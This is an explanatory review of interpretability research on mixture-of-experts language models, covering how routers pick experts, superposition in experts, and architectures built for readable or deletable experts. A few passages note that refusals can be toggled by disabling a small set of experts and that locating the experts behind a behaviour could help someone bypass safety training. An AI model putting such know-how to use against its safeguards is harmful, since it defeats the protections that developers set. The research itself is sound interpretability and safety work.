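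Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. Some experts received tokens from code or scientific papers at far above the average rate, but most received tokens from each source at close to the average rate.

Removing or disabling experts can show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. Lasy and colleagues make this point about results that seem to support the idea that experts specialise by domain. They cite researchers who removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality on code, and others who switched safety refusals on and off by disabling a small set of experts. This matters for safety because disabling an expert to change how a model refuses requests could also change unrelated abilities.

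### Predicting and explaining the choice

Lasy and colleagues built on this hypothesis with RouterInterp, a method that explains in words when a router selects an expert. They first checked that SAE features carry the necessary information by training one simple classifier per expert to predict, from a token's features just before a layer, whether the router would choose that expert. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.730, compared with 0.296 for the table of token frequencies and 0.586 for classifiers that used the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates. When they kept only each token's strongest feature, the score fell to 0.185, so the choice depends on many features at once. The SAE features did worse than raw coordinates in layer 16, where the SAE reconstructed the activations least accurately.

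RouterInterp then finds the features that matter most to each expert. An expert runs if its score is among the *k* highest, so Lasy and colleagues define a margin,

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the *k*-th highest score among the *other* experts. A positive margin means that the expert runs. If its score is 2.0 and the threshold is 1.7, the margin is 0.3. A feature that contributes 0.5 to this margin is decisive, because without it the margin would be −0.2. The method estimates the contribution of feature *j* from its strength $f_j$, its direction $d_j$ and the gradient of the margin:

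$$c_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\; d_j \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

The method averages the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert, subtracts the same average over tokens that did not, and keeps the 45 features with the largest differences. No two experts can have the same feature. For each feature, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) receives passages where the feature is active, some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. The language model then writes one description of when the expert runs.

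Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers picked at random, illustrates the result. Its features include:

- words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister"
- code and scientific notation
- the last parts of brand and company names, such as "GmbH" after "Leica Microsystems"
- electronic components, such as diodes and rectifiers

Another expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. A list of an expert's most common tokens would probably miss rare categories like these, and a summary of its typical passages would be too vague to predict anything.

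To score a description, a second model (GPT-5.6 Luna) reads it and judges 100 new passages. The expert processed at least one token in 15 of these and none in the other 85. In each passage, the model sees certain tokens highlighted and decides whether any of them fits the description in its context. Two people who did the same task agreed with each other on 81% of examples, and the model agreed with people on 86%. The average F1 over five layers of gpt-oss-20b was:

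| Basis of the explanation | F1 |
|---|---|
| List of frequent tokens, used directly | 0.299 |
| Frequent tokens, summarised by a language model | 0.352 |
| Passages ranked by the expert's effect on the residual stream, the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 |
| Frequent pairs of tokens, summarised by a language model | 0.417 |
| Passages ranked by router score | 0.417 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 |

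Lasy and colleagues report that SAE features raised "detection accuracy" on gpt-oss-20b by roughly 65%, from 0.299 to 0.492. The gain on OLMoE was larger, from 0.342 to 0.602. But having a language model summarise token pairs or whole passages, without SAEs, achieves about three fifths of the improvement on gpt-oss-20b. The SAE features score 18% higher than the best of these alternatives.

The explanations are still rough in absolute terms. Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.26. At RouterInterp's average precision and recall, a description matches about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and about 11 where it did not. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, but they used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67.

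RouterInterp's descriptions also get longer as they improve. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to the score. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the set of experts chosen for a token, or the token's path through the layers, might be easier to interpret than single experts, since there are many more sets and paths than experts.

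### Why the choice doesn't reveal the computation

Even a perfect account of routing would describe only which inputs each expert receives. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that have similar meanings or tokens that need similar processing. Tokens about injuries and diodes might go to the same expert because it has a separate mechanism for each, or because both need the same operation at that layer. The routing record is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining what the expert does to the residual stream.

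Herbst and colleagues measured how selective each expert in OLMoE was in the tokens it received and, separately, in the words it made more likely. Selectivity in the words rose sharply in the late layers and was strongest for narrow categories of words. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, for instance, may consistently promote the same few symbols but receive tokens from any subject, so it would look like a generalist if judged by its routing alone.

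## Are trained experts easier to interpret than the layers of a dense network?

Researchers have a reason to expect less superposition in an expert than in a dense layer, because the expert processes only the tokens it receives. If French text goes to one expert and Java code to another, the features for French and Java don't have to share neurons.

### Superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea in networks small enough to measure exactly. The input is a list of *n* numbers, each of which stands for one artificial feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Each expert *e* compresses the input into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

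$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\left((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A router picks *k* experts for each input, and the network's output is a weighted average of their reconstructions.

Column *i* of the matrix $W^e$, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the expert stores feature *i*. The share of a dimension that this feature gets is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

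where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, as in the earlier example of superposition, each $D_i$ is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Chaudhari and colleagues also counted features per dimension, which is 1.5 in this example. Any value above 1 means superposition.

Here, "more monosemantic" means having less superposition. But neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, so a network that counts as more monosemantic may still have neurons that are hard to interpret.

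The main experiment compared a dense network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions with MoE networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. But the dense network reconstructed its input better than the MoE networks did at every level of feature sparsity. This advantage shrank as the number of experts grew.

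Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the cleaner features to sparser routing, but all three MoE networks ran 20% to 25% of their experts. The result therefore shows an effect of having more and smaller experts. The measure may also exaggerate the trend. It weights each expert by how much the network uses it and divides the total by *k*, the number of experts that run at a time. The paper describes this weight both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average router weight, but these differ when more than one expert runs. If the weight is the average router weight, dividing by *k* would make the score of the 20-expert network, which runs five experts at a time, five times too low. The comparison between the dense network and the 4-expert network, which runs one at a time, doesn't have this problem.

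Dense toy networks also show sharp thresholds, which researchers call phase changes. As a feature becomes rarer or more important, the network switches abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced these thresholds in dense networks with two or three features. When they added one or two more experts, most of the thresholds became gradual transitions. They conclude that it is misleading to think of an MoE model as a collection of dense ones, because the router changes which inputs each expert learns from. An analyst therefore can't rely on theory developed for dense networks to predict which features an expert will superpose.

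Even in these simple networks, many experts stored no feature monosemantically. Among 1,000 experts from 100 networks with a standard initialization, 461 stored none and 387 stored only one. Setting the router's initial weights so that each expert began with its own group of features reduced the number that stored none to 335. To remove superposition through routing alone, a network might need a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 20 features and up to five active at a time, that would take 15,504 experts.

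### One neuron per concept

*The Expert Strikes Back*, which Herbst and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, asks whether trained language models show the same effect. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones, pairing most of them by active parameters. Four of the pairs were:

| MoE model | Dense model | Experts per layer: running / total | Neurons in the MoE model | Neurons in the dense model |
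|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-1B | 8 / 64 | 1.0 million | 0.13 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | 8 / 128 | 4.7 million | 0.35 million |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 / 65 | 4.7 million | 0.23 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Pythia-12B | 2 / 8 | 3.7 million | 0.74 million |

The neuron counts are approximations based on the layer sizes that Herbst and colleagues list. The other MoE models were gpt-oss-20b and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and the other dense models were OLMo-7B and Ministral-3-3B.

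They used k-sparse probing on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX, 20 features of code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, tested each probe on a quarter of its tokens, and reported the result for the best layer or expert.

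The MoE models did better on nearly every concept in all four categories. The gap was largest when the probe could use only one neuron, and the experts' scores hardly improved when it could use more.

The gap is modest in absolute terms. Herbst and colleagues plot the average F1 scores of these pairs on a scale from 0.80 to 1.00, so the difference is at most about 0.2, and the best single neuron in a dense model already does fairly well. The MoE models differ even less from one another, with all their averages between 0.90 and 1.00. Those with the sparsest routing, which run about 6% of their experts, scored highest, and Mixtral, which runs 25%, scored lowest. From this trend, they suggest that the next generation of models "may be inherently transparent by design". Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts, or under 2%, is far outside the range they tested.

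### Were the models comparable?

Herbst and colleagues did not match the models they compared by training data. GLM-4.7-Flash and Llama-3.2-3B come from different developers, as do Mixtral and Pythia-12B. Pythia also uses a different type of neuron from every other model in the study. The researchers did not match the models by loss either, so the MoE models may have cleaner neurons partly because they are better models.

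OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, the dense model of about the same total size. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sparse routing is the main cause. The result does make the number of parameters an unlikely explanation. But OLMoE has about three times as many neurons, each of them smaller, so a search for the best single neuron has more candidates.

The search could also have inflated the MoE scores by picking the best of many experts that were each tested on few tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average expert receives only about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test. If every expert had a neuron that recognised a concept with 90% accuracy, one or two of the model's 6,144 experts would score 100% by chance. In a dense model with equally good neurons and 36 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, the best layer would score only about 92%.

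This effect gets stronger as routing gets sparser, because each expert receives fewer tokens and the sparser models in the study also have more experts. Mixtral has only 256 experts, with about 312 test tokens each. Luck would therefore produce the same trend that Herbst and colleagues found, but they don't report enough to show how much of the trend it explains.

A related problem is that they balanced the positive and negative tokens before selecting those that went to a given expert, so the selected tokens may no longer be balanced. If nine out of ten tokens that reach an expert are closing brackets, a probe that labels every token a closing bracket has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced tokens. A neuron's high score could therefore be due to the router's selection of tokens rather than to the neuron itself.

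Researchers could remove most of these problems without training new models. They could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, rebalance the tokens after routing, and divide dense layers into random groups of neurons so that both kinds of model have the same number of candidates to choose from. If the gap remained, the main alternative explanations left would be differences in training data and loss.

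The probes also test only half of what "monosemantic" means. A high score shows that a neuron can distinguish, say, numerators from other tokens in scientific papers, but not that it is silent for unrelated concepts elsewhere. Most of the 58 concepts are also features of a text's form that a simple rule can detect, so the results may not carry over to concepts such as deception.

### Models trained on the same data

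Two studies trained dense and MoE models on identical data, and neither found that the MoE models were clearly easier to interpret. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of expert and includes standard MoE and dense models as baselines. Both baselines had 19 layers and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens with nearly the same computation per token. The MoE baseline reached a much lower loss, 2.22 compared with 2.45 for the dense one.

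They examined the 768 coordinates of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. A language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) described each coordinate from 20 passages in which it was strongly active, then judged how well the description fitted 20 others. To penalise vague descriptions, Mankash and colleagues also scored passages against the description of a different coordinate. If *r* is the score with the right description and *q* the score with the wrong one, the specificity is

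$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

The descriptions fitted the MoE model's coordinates better than the dense model's (0.630 compared with 0.573), but so did the wrong descriptions (0.495 compared with 0.317). The MoE model's specificity was therefore lower, at 0.268 compared with 0.375 for the dense model.

This doesn't directly contradict Herbst and colleagues, because a layer's output coordinates are not neurons. All the active experts add their results into the same 768 numbers, so even perfectly clean neurons could produce mixed coordinates. In both models, the coordinates were no more specific than random directions in the same space, so the output coordinates had no special meaning in either architecture. Mankash and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model for readability, and the experts in their MoE model had eight neurons each.

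*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared the features of a dense model and an MoE model, each with 5 layers and the same number of active parameters, trained on the same billion tokens. It used a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a direction in both. If the direction is much longer in one model, the feature mainly belongs to that model. Of the features, 18,940 were shared, 3,226 belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 belonged mainly to the MoE model.

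They conclude that the MoE model has more specialised representations. However, the features found only in the MoE model were active more often than the shared features, while those found only in the dense model were active less often. A specialised feature, such as one for a single programming language, should be active rarely, so these figures seem to count against the conclusion. They did not examine what the features respond to, and they recommend doing so in future work. Many of the "shared" features also had quite different directions in the two models, and some had opposite directions.

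### Labelling whole experts

If experts are coherent, an analyst could label each one as a unit without training SAEs. Herbst and colleagues tried this on all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE and Qwen3. For each expert, they ranked passages by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence label based on 20 of the top 40 passages and the words that the expert promoted most. It then used the label to separate 10 more of the top passages from 10 that belonged to other experts.

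Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 exceeded 0.9. Herbst and colleagues describe several kinds of expert:

- An early expert in OLMoE completes chemical and biological terms, such as those that contain "-amine".
- One in ERNIE predicts what follows words such as "and" and "or".
- One in OLMoE handles patents and legal citations.
- One in the last layer of OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets.
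- One in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

These labels describe each expert at its most active. The passages came from a sample of 2 million tokens, of which an average Qwen3 expert would process about 125,000, so 40 passages cover only a small part of what it processes. This helps explain why the method did much worse when Lasy and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-20b and tested the labels on more typical passages.

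In one failure, an OLMoE expert received a label about completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages. But the expert also turned "j" into "jungle" and "An" into "Answers", and continued file paths and web addresses. With this label, the scorer recognised only 3 of the 10 positive passages.

To check whether the labels capture what experts do, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 experts in OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test sentences for each from its label alone. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should run at the second "the" and promote "room". They ranked the experts in the layer by their estimated direct contribution to the target word's score, and in most cases the expert being tested was among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

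These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token and the rest contribute nothing, so a place in the top eight often shows little more than that the router chose the expert. An average expert is also idle for 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is unremarkable as a control. The router did consistently choose the labelled expert on sentences written to match its label, and this is the useful result. Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they did not remove an expert or change its output, so they have not shown that the model needs the expert to predict the word.

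### Following features back to experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute without choosing a list of concepts in advance. They trained SAEs with about a million features each on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, and an SAE computes the strength of an active feature *i* as a constant plus the dot product of a vector $w_i$ with that output. The strength therefore divides exactly among the experts:

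$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j\; w_i \cdot E_j(x)$$

Zhuo and colleagues calculated each expert's share of a feature's strength, ignoring negative contributions. If one expert adds 1.2 to the feature's strength, another adds 0.3 and the others add nothing, the first has a share of 80%. They said that an expert dominates a feature if its average share is at least 20%. Depending on the layer, 85% to 93% of features were dominated by one or two experts. In layer 30, the strongest expert supplied 51% of a feature's strength on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Different experts mostly dominated different features.

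They then had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each of the 128 experts in layer 30. In one expert, 86.7% of the features related to Java development, compared with 1.9% of a random sample of features from the other experts. In a second expert, 78.6% related to websites, and in a third, 78.1% related to geometry. A model sorted the experts into groups, including 28 under computing, 21 under text form (such as punctuation and document structure) and 20 under mathematics and reasoning.

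This is better evidence of specialisation than counts of routed tokens, because it measures what experts contribute to the layer's output. But it covers one model, and the researchers selected the three experts above as examples. In a fourth expert, for arithmetic and polynomials, only 59.1% of the features were on that theme. Expert 72, labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", is the most awkward case. One of its features is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, while others concern exercise and health.

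*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, also presented at ICML 2026, uses SAE features to define a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how strongly experts specialise by meaning. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. The paper suggests an optimal degree of specialisation exists. If so, optimising for performance will not automatically make experts ever more specialised, which weakens the hope that scaling alone will make MoE models transparent.

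### Specialists or bundles of unrelated features?

Herbst and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues describe experts as specialists, while Lasy and colleagues describe them as bundles of unrelated features. Part of the disagreement disappears once one separates what each study measured:

| What the study examined | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| single neurons inside an expert, on tokens it received | one neuron often predicts a concept well | Herbst and colleagues |
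| passages where an expert adds most to the residual stream | a short label usually fits | Herbst and colleagues |
| features in the layer's output | one or two experts dominate most features | Zhuo and colleagues |
| features that predict the router's choice | 20 features fall into about 11 groups by meaning | Lasy and colleagues |
| coordinates of the layer's output | less specific than in a dense model | Mankash and colleagues |

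These results can all be true of the same model. An expert that receives unrelated kinds of tokens from the router could still have one neuron that responds only to bruises and another that responds only to diodes. An expert that closes brackets has a narrow task, but it could belong to one of the standing committees that Wang and colleagues describe if text on every subject uses brackets.

The inputs in some bundles may also share an operation that sorting by topic misses. The OLMoE expert that completes "i.e.", "jungle" and file paths seems to continue a piece of text from its first character or two, though its inputs have no common subject. Binary search and physical fitness have no obvious operation in common, so expert 72 looks like a bundle of unrelated functions.

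Herbst and colleagues infer that late experts specialise in tasks rather than broad domains, because these experts were most selective for narrow categories of words. But selectivity scores almost always rise as the categories get narrower. An expert that promotes only biology words favours one broad category and also a few narrow ones, so a domain expert could produce the same pattern.

The number of experts may explain more of the conflict. Lasy and colleagues studied layers with 32 or 64 experts, while Zhuo and colleagues studied layers with 128. With more experts, each has to cover fewer kinds of text, so its features can be more closely related. Applying both methods to the same layer of the same model would show how much of the conflict comes from the methods rather than the models.

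### What it costs to label the parts

Even if experts are easier to label than dense layers, there are many more of them. If all 93 layers of Kimi K3 have 896 experts each, the model has about 83,000. Automatically generating a short description of each is feasible, and takes much less compute than training an SAE for every layer. But the most detailed accounts of experts so far, by Lasy and colleagues and by Zhuo and colleagues, both rely on SAEs, so they lose the compute advantage that made experts an attractive unit of analysis.

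Labels for single experts also leave out how experts work together. A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts at a time has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. In the layer that Zhuo and colleagues examined most closely, about half of a typical feature's strength came from experts other than the strongest one. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that features may be in superposition across experts, which labels for individual experts would not reveal.

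A computation also spans many layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 384 experts for each token, and each reads a residual stream that attention and earlier experts have changed. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" doesn't explain how the model detected the open bracket, because attention has to bring that information from an earlier token. Herbst and colleagues leave tracing such sequences of experts to future work. They also warn that finding the experts behind a behaviour could help someone bypass a model's safety training.

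## Can experts be designed so that each has one readable function?

Ordinary MoE models are trained for performance, and their experts specialise only as a by-product, if they specialise at all. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense layers, but many experts still handle unrelated kinds of text. Some researchers have therefore tried to design readable experts by making them more numerous, more sparsely active or much smaller. Others train particular experts to hold one kind of knowledge so that a developer can delete that knowledge.

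### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

If experts cover unrelated subjects because a layer has too few of them, the obvious remedy is to add more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave each layer 262,144. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. In the "horizontal" version, bottom half *i* reads the residual stream and computes a few neurons, and top half *j* writes the result back:

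$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Any bottom half can combine with any top half, so four of each make 16 experts and eight of each make 64. Doubling the number of stored halves quadruples the number of experts, so the parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts. Monet stores 512 of each kind per layer, which make 262,144 experts. In its 1.4-billion-parameter version, each half has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, so the 1,024 halves in a layer contain about 34 million weights, compared with 17 billion if every expert were stored separately.

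The router scores the bottom and top halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores. The router therefore can't activate experts (1,3) and (2,4) without also activating (1,4) and (2,3). Monet reduces this problem by running several independent routers in parallel. Training adds one penalty for uneven use of the halves and another for spreading a token's weight over many of them.

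The 512 bottom halves together have 8,192 neurons, the same as an ordinary dense layer of that width. *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained*, a post on LessWrong, therefore describes Monet as a standard feed-forward layer with most of its activations set to zero and the rest redirected to different output weights. The layer computes all its neurons before discarding most of them, so it loses the usual efficiency advantage of an MoE model. By Park and colleagues' figures, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet needs about 8% more computation than the dense model they compare it with.

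Monet and Llama-style dense models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The version of Monet that splits experts "vertically" into left and right halves did better than the horizontal version but slightly worse than the dense models. At the largest size, it averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the dense model. With five worked examples in the prompt, the averages were 55.0% and 56.7%. Monet also had about 8% more parameters.

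The evidence that single experts are monosemantic consists of examples. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a third to "Bay" in "Bay Area". But the third also responds to "Water" in "El Paso Water", and an expert labelled "Biology" responds to "tort" in "tortoise", "tortured" and "tortilla". The LessWrong post points out that Park and colleagues did not count how many experts have a clear meaning.

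### Deleting a subject from Monet

Park and colleagues tested groups of experts more thoroughly. They divided the questions in MMLU into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly there as in any other. They then deleted each domain's experts in turn. For comparison, they deleted the most active experts for each domain from OLMoE and the most relevant neurons from a dense model. Averaged over the 14 domains, accuracy changed by:

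| Model | Target domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4B | −2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| OLMoE | −4.9 points | −2.2 points |
| Dense model, 1.3B | −2.2 points | −1.1 points |

Monet's deletions were the most selective, but they removed little. Deleting the biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Chemistry accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but from only 29.6%. Deleting the law experts lowered law accuracy by less than a point. Most of the damage to other subjects was in related ones. For example, deleting the biology experts also lowered health accuracy by 1.9 points.

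A fourth comparison, with SAEs on Google's Gemma 2, is less informative because the result mainly reflects how poorly those SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. Inserting the SAEs lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points before Park and colleagues suppressed any feature, and suppressing the biology features then had almost no effect on accuracy in biology.

The effects were much larger in a version of Monet trained on code. Deleting its Python experts cut the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts from 31.6% to 1.1%, but lowered the results for five other languages by only 1.1 points on average. The model may have lost the ability to write Python more than the ability to solve the problems. When asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, it wrote a C-style main function. Blocking the late French experts in Qwen3 had a similar effect.

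Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose activity correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77% without affecting average benchmark performance. The correlations were only about 0.35 in the examples they show, and one of the "toxic" experts responds to the names of diseases. All these experiments deleted thousands of experts at a time, so they support the labels of groups but provide little evidence about any single expert.

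### MoE-X: choosing the sparsest experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the observation that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer. If $z^{(j)}$ is the vector of neuron activations in expert *j* and $g_j$ its router weight, then

$$y = \sum_j g_j\,W^{(j)} z^{(j)} = \left[\,W^{(1)} \cdots W^{(N)}\right] \begin{bmatrix} g_1 z^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ g_N z^{(N)} \end{bmatrix}$$

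Width and sparse activity should both reduce superposition, but in a standard MoE model nearly every neuron in the chosen experts is active. MoE-X makes activity sparser in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, so many of their activations are exactly zero, and its router favors the experts with the fewest predicted active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the experts' weights. For each input coordinate *i*, it treats the weights that connect that coordinate to an expert's *D* neurons as random draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A neuron's value before the ReLU is then also normally distributed, with

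$$\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

The chance that it is positive is $\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected number of active neurons is $D\,\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, the formula gives about 325 active neurons if the ratio is −1 and about 47 if it is −2, so the router would rank an expert with a ratio of −2 above one with a ratio of −1. The estimates correlated strongly with the true counts. Training also adjusts the weights through this formula, which makes the experts sparser. However, an expert with few active neurons may have little to contribute, and only the objective of predicting text well discourages the router from choosing such experts.

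To score interpretability, Yang and colleagues trained small models on written records of chess games, where the position on the board provides a known set of concepts. There are 768 facts of the form "a white knight is on f3", one for each square and type of piece. *Coverage* takes the neuron that best predicts each fact and averages the F1 scores. *Reconstruction* measures how well one can rebuild the whole board using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. All the models had the same number of active parameters:

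| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

The new router accounts for little of the improvement. Reconstruction was already 0.829 with ReLU and a standard router. Yang and colleagues built MoE-X from a trained dense model, and this mattered more than the router. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, reconstruction was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that they trained for longer.

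Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't work independently because they share halves. But Yang's team tested whether single neurons match single facts, while Monet's deletion experiments concern whole subjects, so the results don't contradict each other.

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text and measured its perplexity, a version of the loss for which lower is better. The small MoE-X reached 19.4 on one collection of web pages, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 and 18.4 for a standard MoE model. It had 180 million active parameters, while the dense model had 124 million. A language model's descriptions of MoE-X neurons were about as accurate as its descriptions of SAE features from GPT-2. Descriptions of the medium MoE-X's neurons were more accurate than those of the SAE features, but that SAE came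 from the small GPT-2. Many of the example neurons respond to simple patterns, such as the colon in a time or a currency symbol before a number. Yang and colleagues did not switch off or change any neuron to test its description.

### Experts with a single output direction

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made experts as small as possible. Each of their experts has one input vector *v* and one output vector *u*, and adds

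$$\Delta h = w\,\text{SiLU}(v \cdot h)\,u$$

to the residual stream, where *w* is the router weight and SiLU is a smooth threshold function. The term in front of *u* is a single number. If $v \cdot h$ is 2, the expert adds 1.76*wu*, and if it is 0.5, the expert adds 0.31*wu*. The direction never changes, which is what "rank-1" means. An expert with 16 neurons could write any mixture of 16 directions.

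Ternovtsii and Bilak read the direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, and listing the ten words with the highest scores. For one expert in the last layer, the top words include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". Other experts promote European capitals or words that connect sentences, such as "moreover".

Their router projects each token to a 64-dimensional vector and compares it with each expert's centroid, which is a learned vector. The score is 30 times the cosine of the angle between them, so an expert with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.8. Since tokens and experts share a space, an analyst can see from an expert's position which tokens it will receive.

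They inspected the word lists of all 8,192 experts in a model of about 80 million parameters. About 15% were clear specialists, with all ten words fitting one category. Another 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% mostly collected very common tokens and formatting fragments. The remaining 65% were "moderately polysemantic".

This undercuts the paper's claim that rank-1 experts are "monosemantic by construction". A single direction can promote several unrelated groups of words. Every neuron in a dense feed-forward layer also has a single output direction, and researchers had already interpreted such neurons through the unembedding matrix. A rank-1 expert is essentially a neuron with its own entry in the router. The study doesn't report what share of a dense model's neurons are specialists, so it can't show that the design helps.

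How well the rank-1 model performs relative to a dense model depends on whether the two are matched on computation per token or on parameters. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a companion paper, reports a perplexity of 33.9 for the rank-1 model, 34.5 for a dense model with equal computation per token and 29.4 for a dense model with equal parameters, which used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation. A standard router with more parameters reached 32.8. Even frozen random centroids reached 35.0, so the model gains little performance from a router that groups tokens meaningfully.

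Ternovtsii and Bilak tested their labels causally by blocking single experts. Blocking an expert labelled "temporal" lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking a "geographic" one lowered the probability of place words by 23%. For two other categories, blocking the expert had almost no effect because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert is usually inactive.

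Rewriting the geographic expert's output vector was a cleaner test. It lowered the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on the control prompts. The researchers also steered the router by moving tokens toward an expert's centroid, which raised the probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. This changes the routing of every expert in the layer, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't isolate one expert's effect. Steering had a much weaker effect on military and legal words, raising their probability by about 20%.

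### Training experts so that a developer can delete them

Giving a group of experts a known function is easier than making each expert readable. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 14 billion total parameters on a trillion tokens, restricting all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. Documents on similar subjects came to share pools without anyone labelling them. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a standard MoE model. The complete model scored within two points of the standard one on every set of tests. These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but the discarded experts may also contain information about it.

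Deleting experts removes dangerous knowledge only if the rest of the model does not also contain it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method that moves such knowledge into new experts. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a conventional unlearning method, RMU, to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

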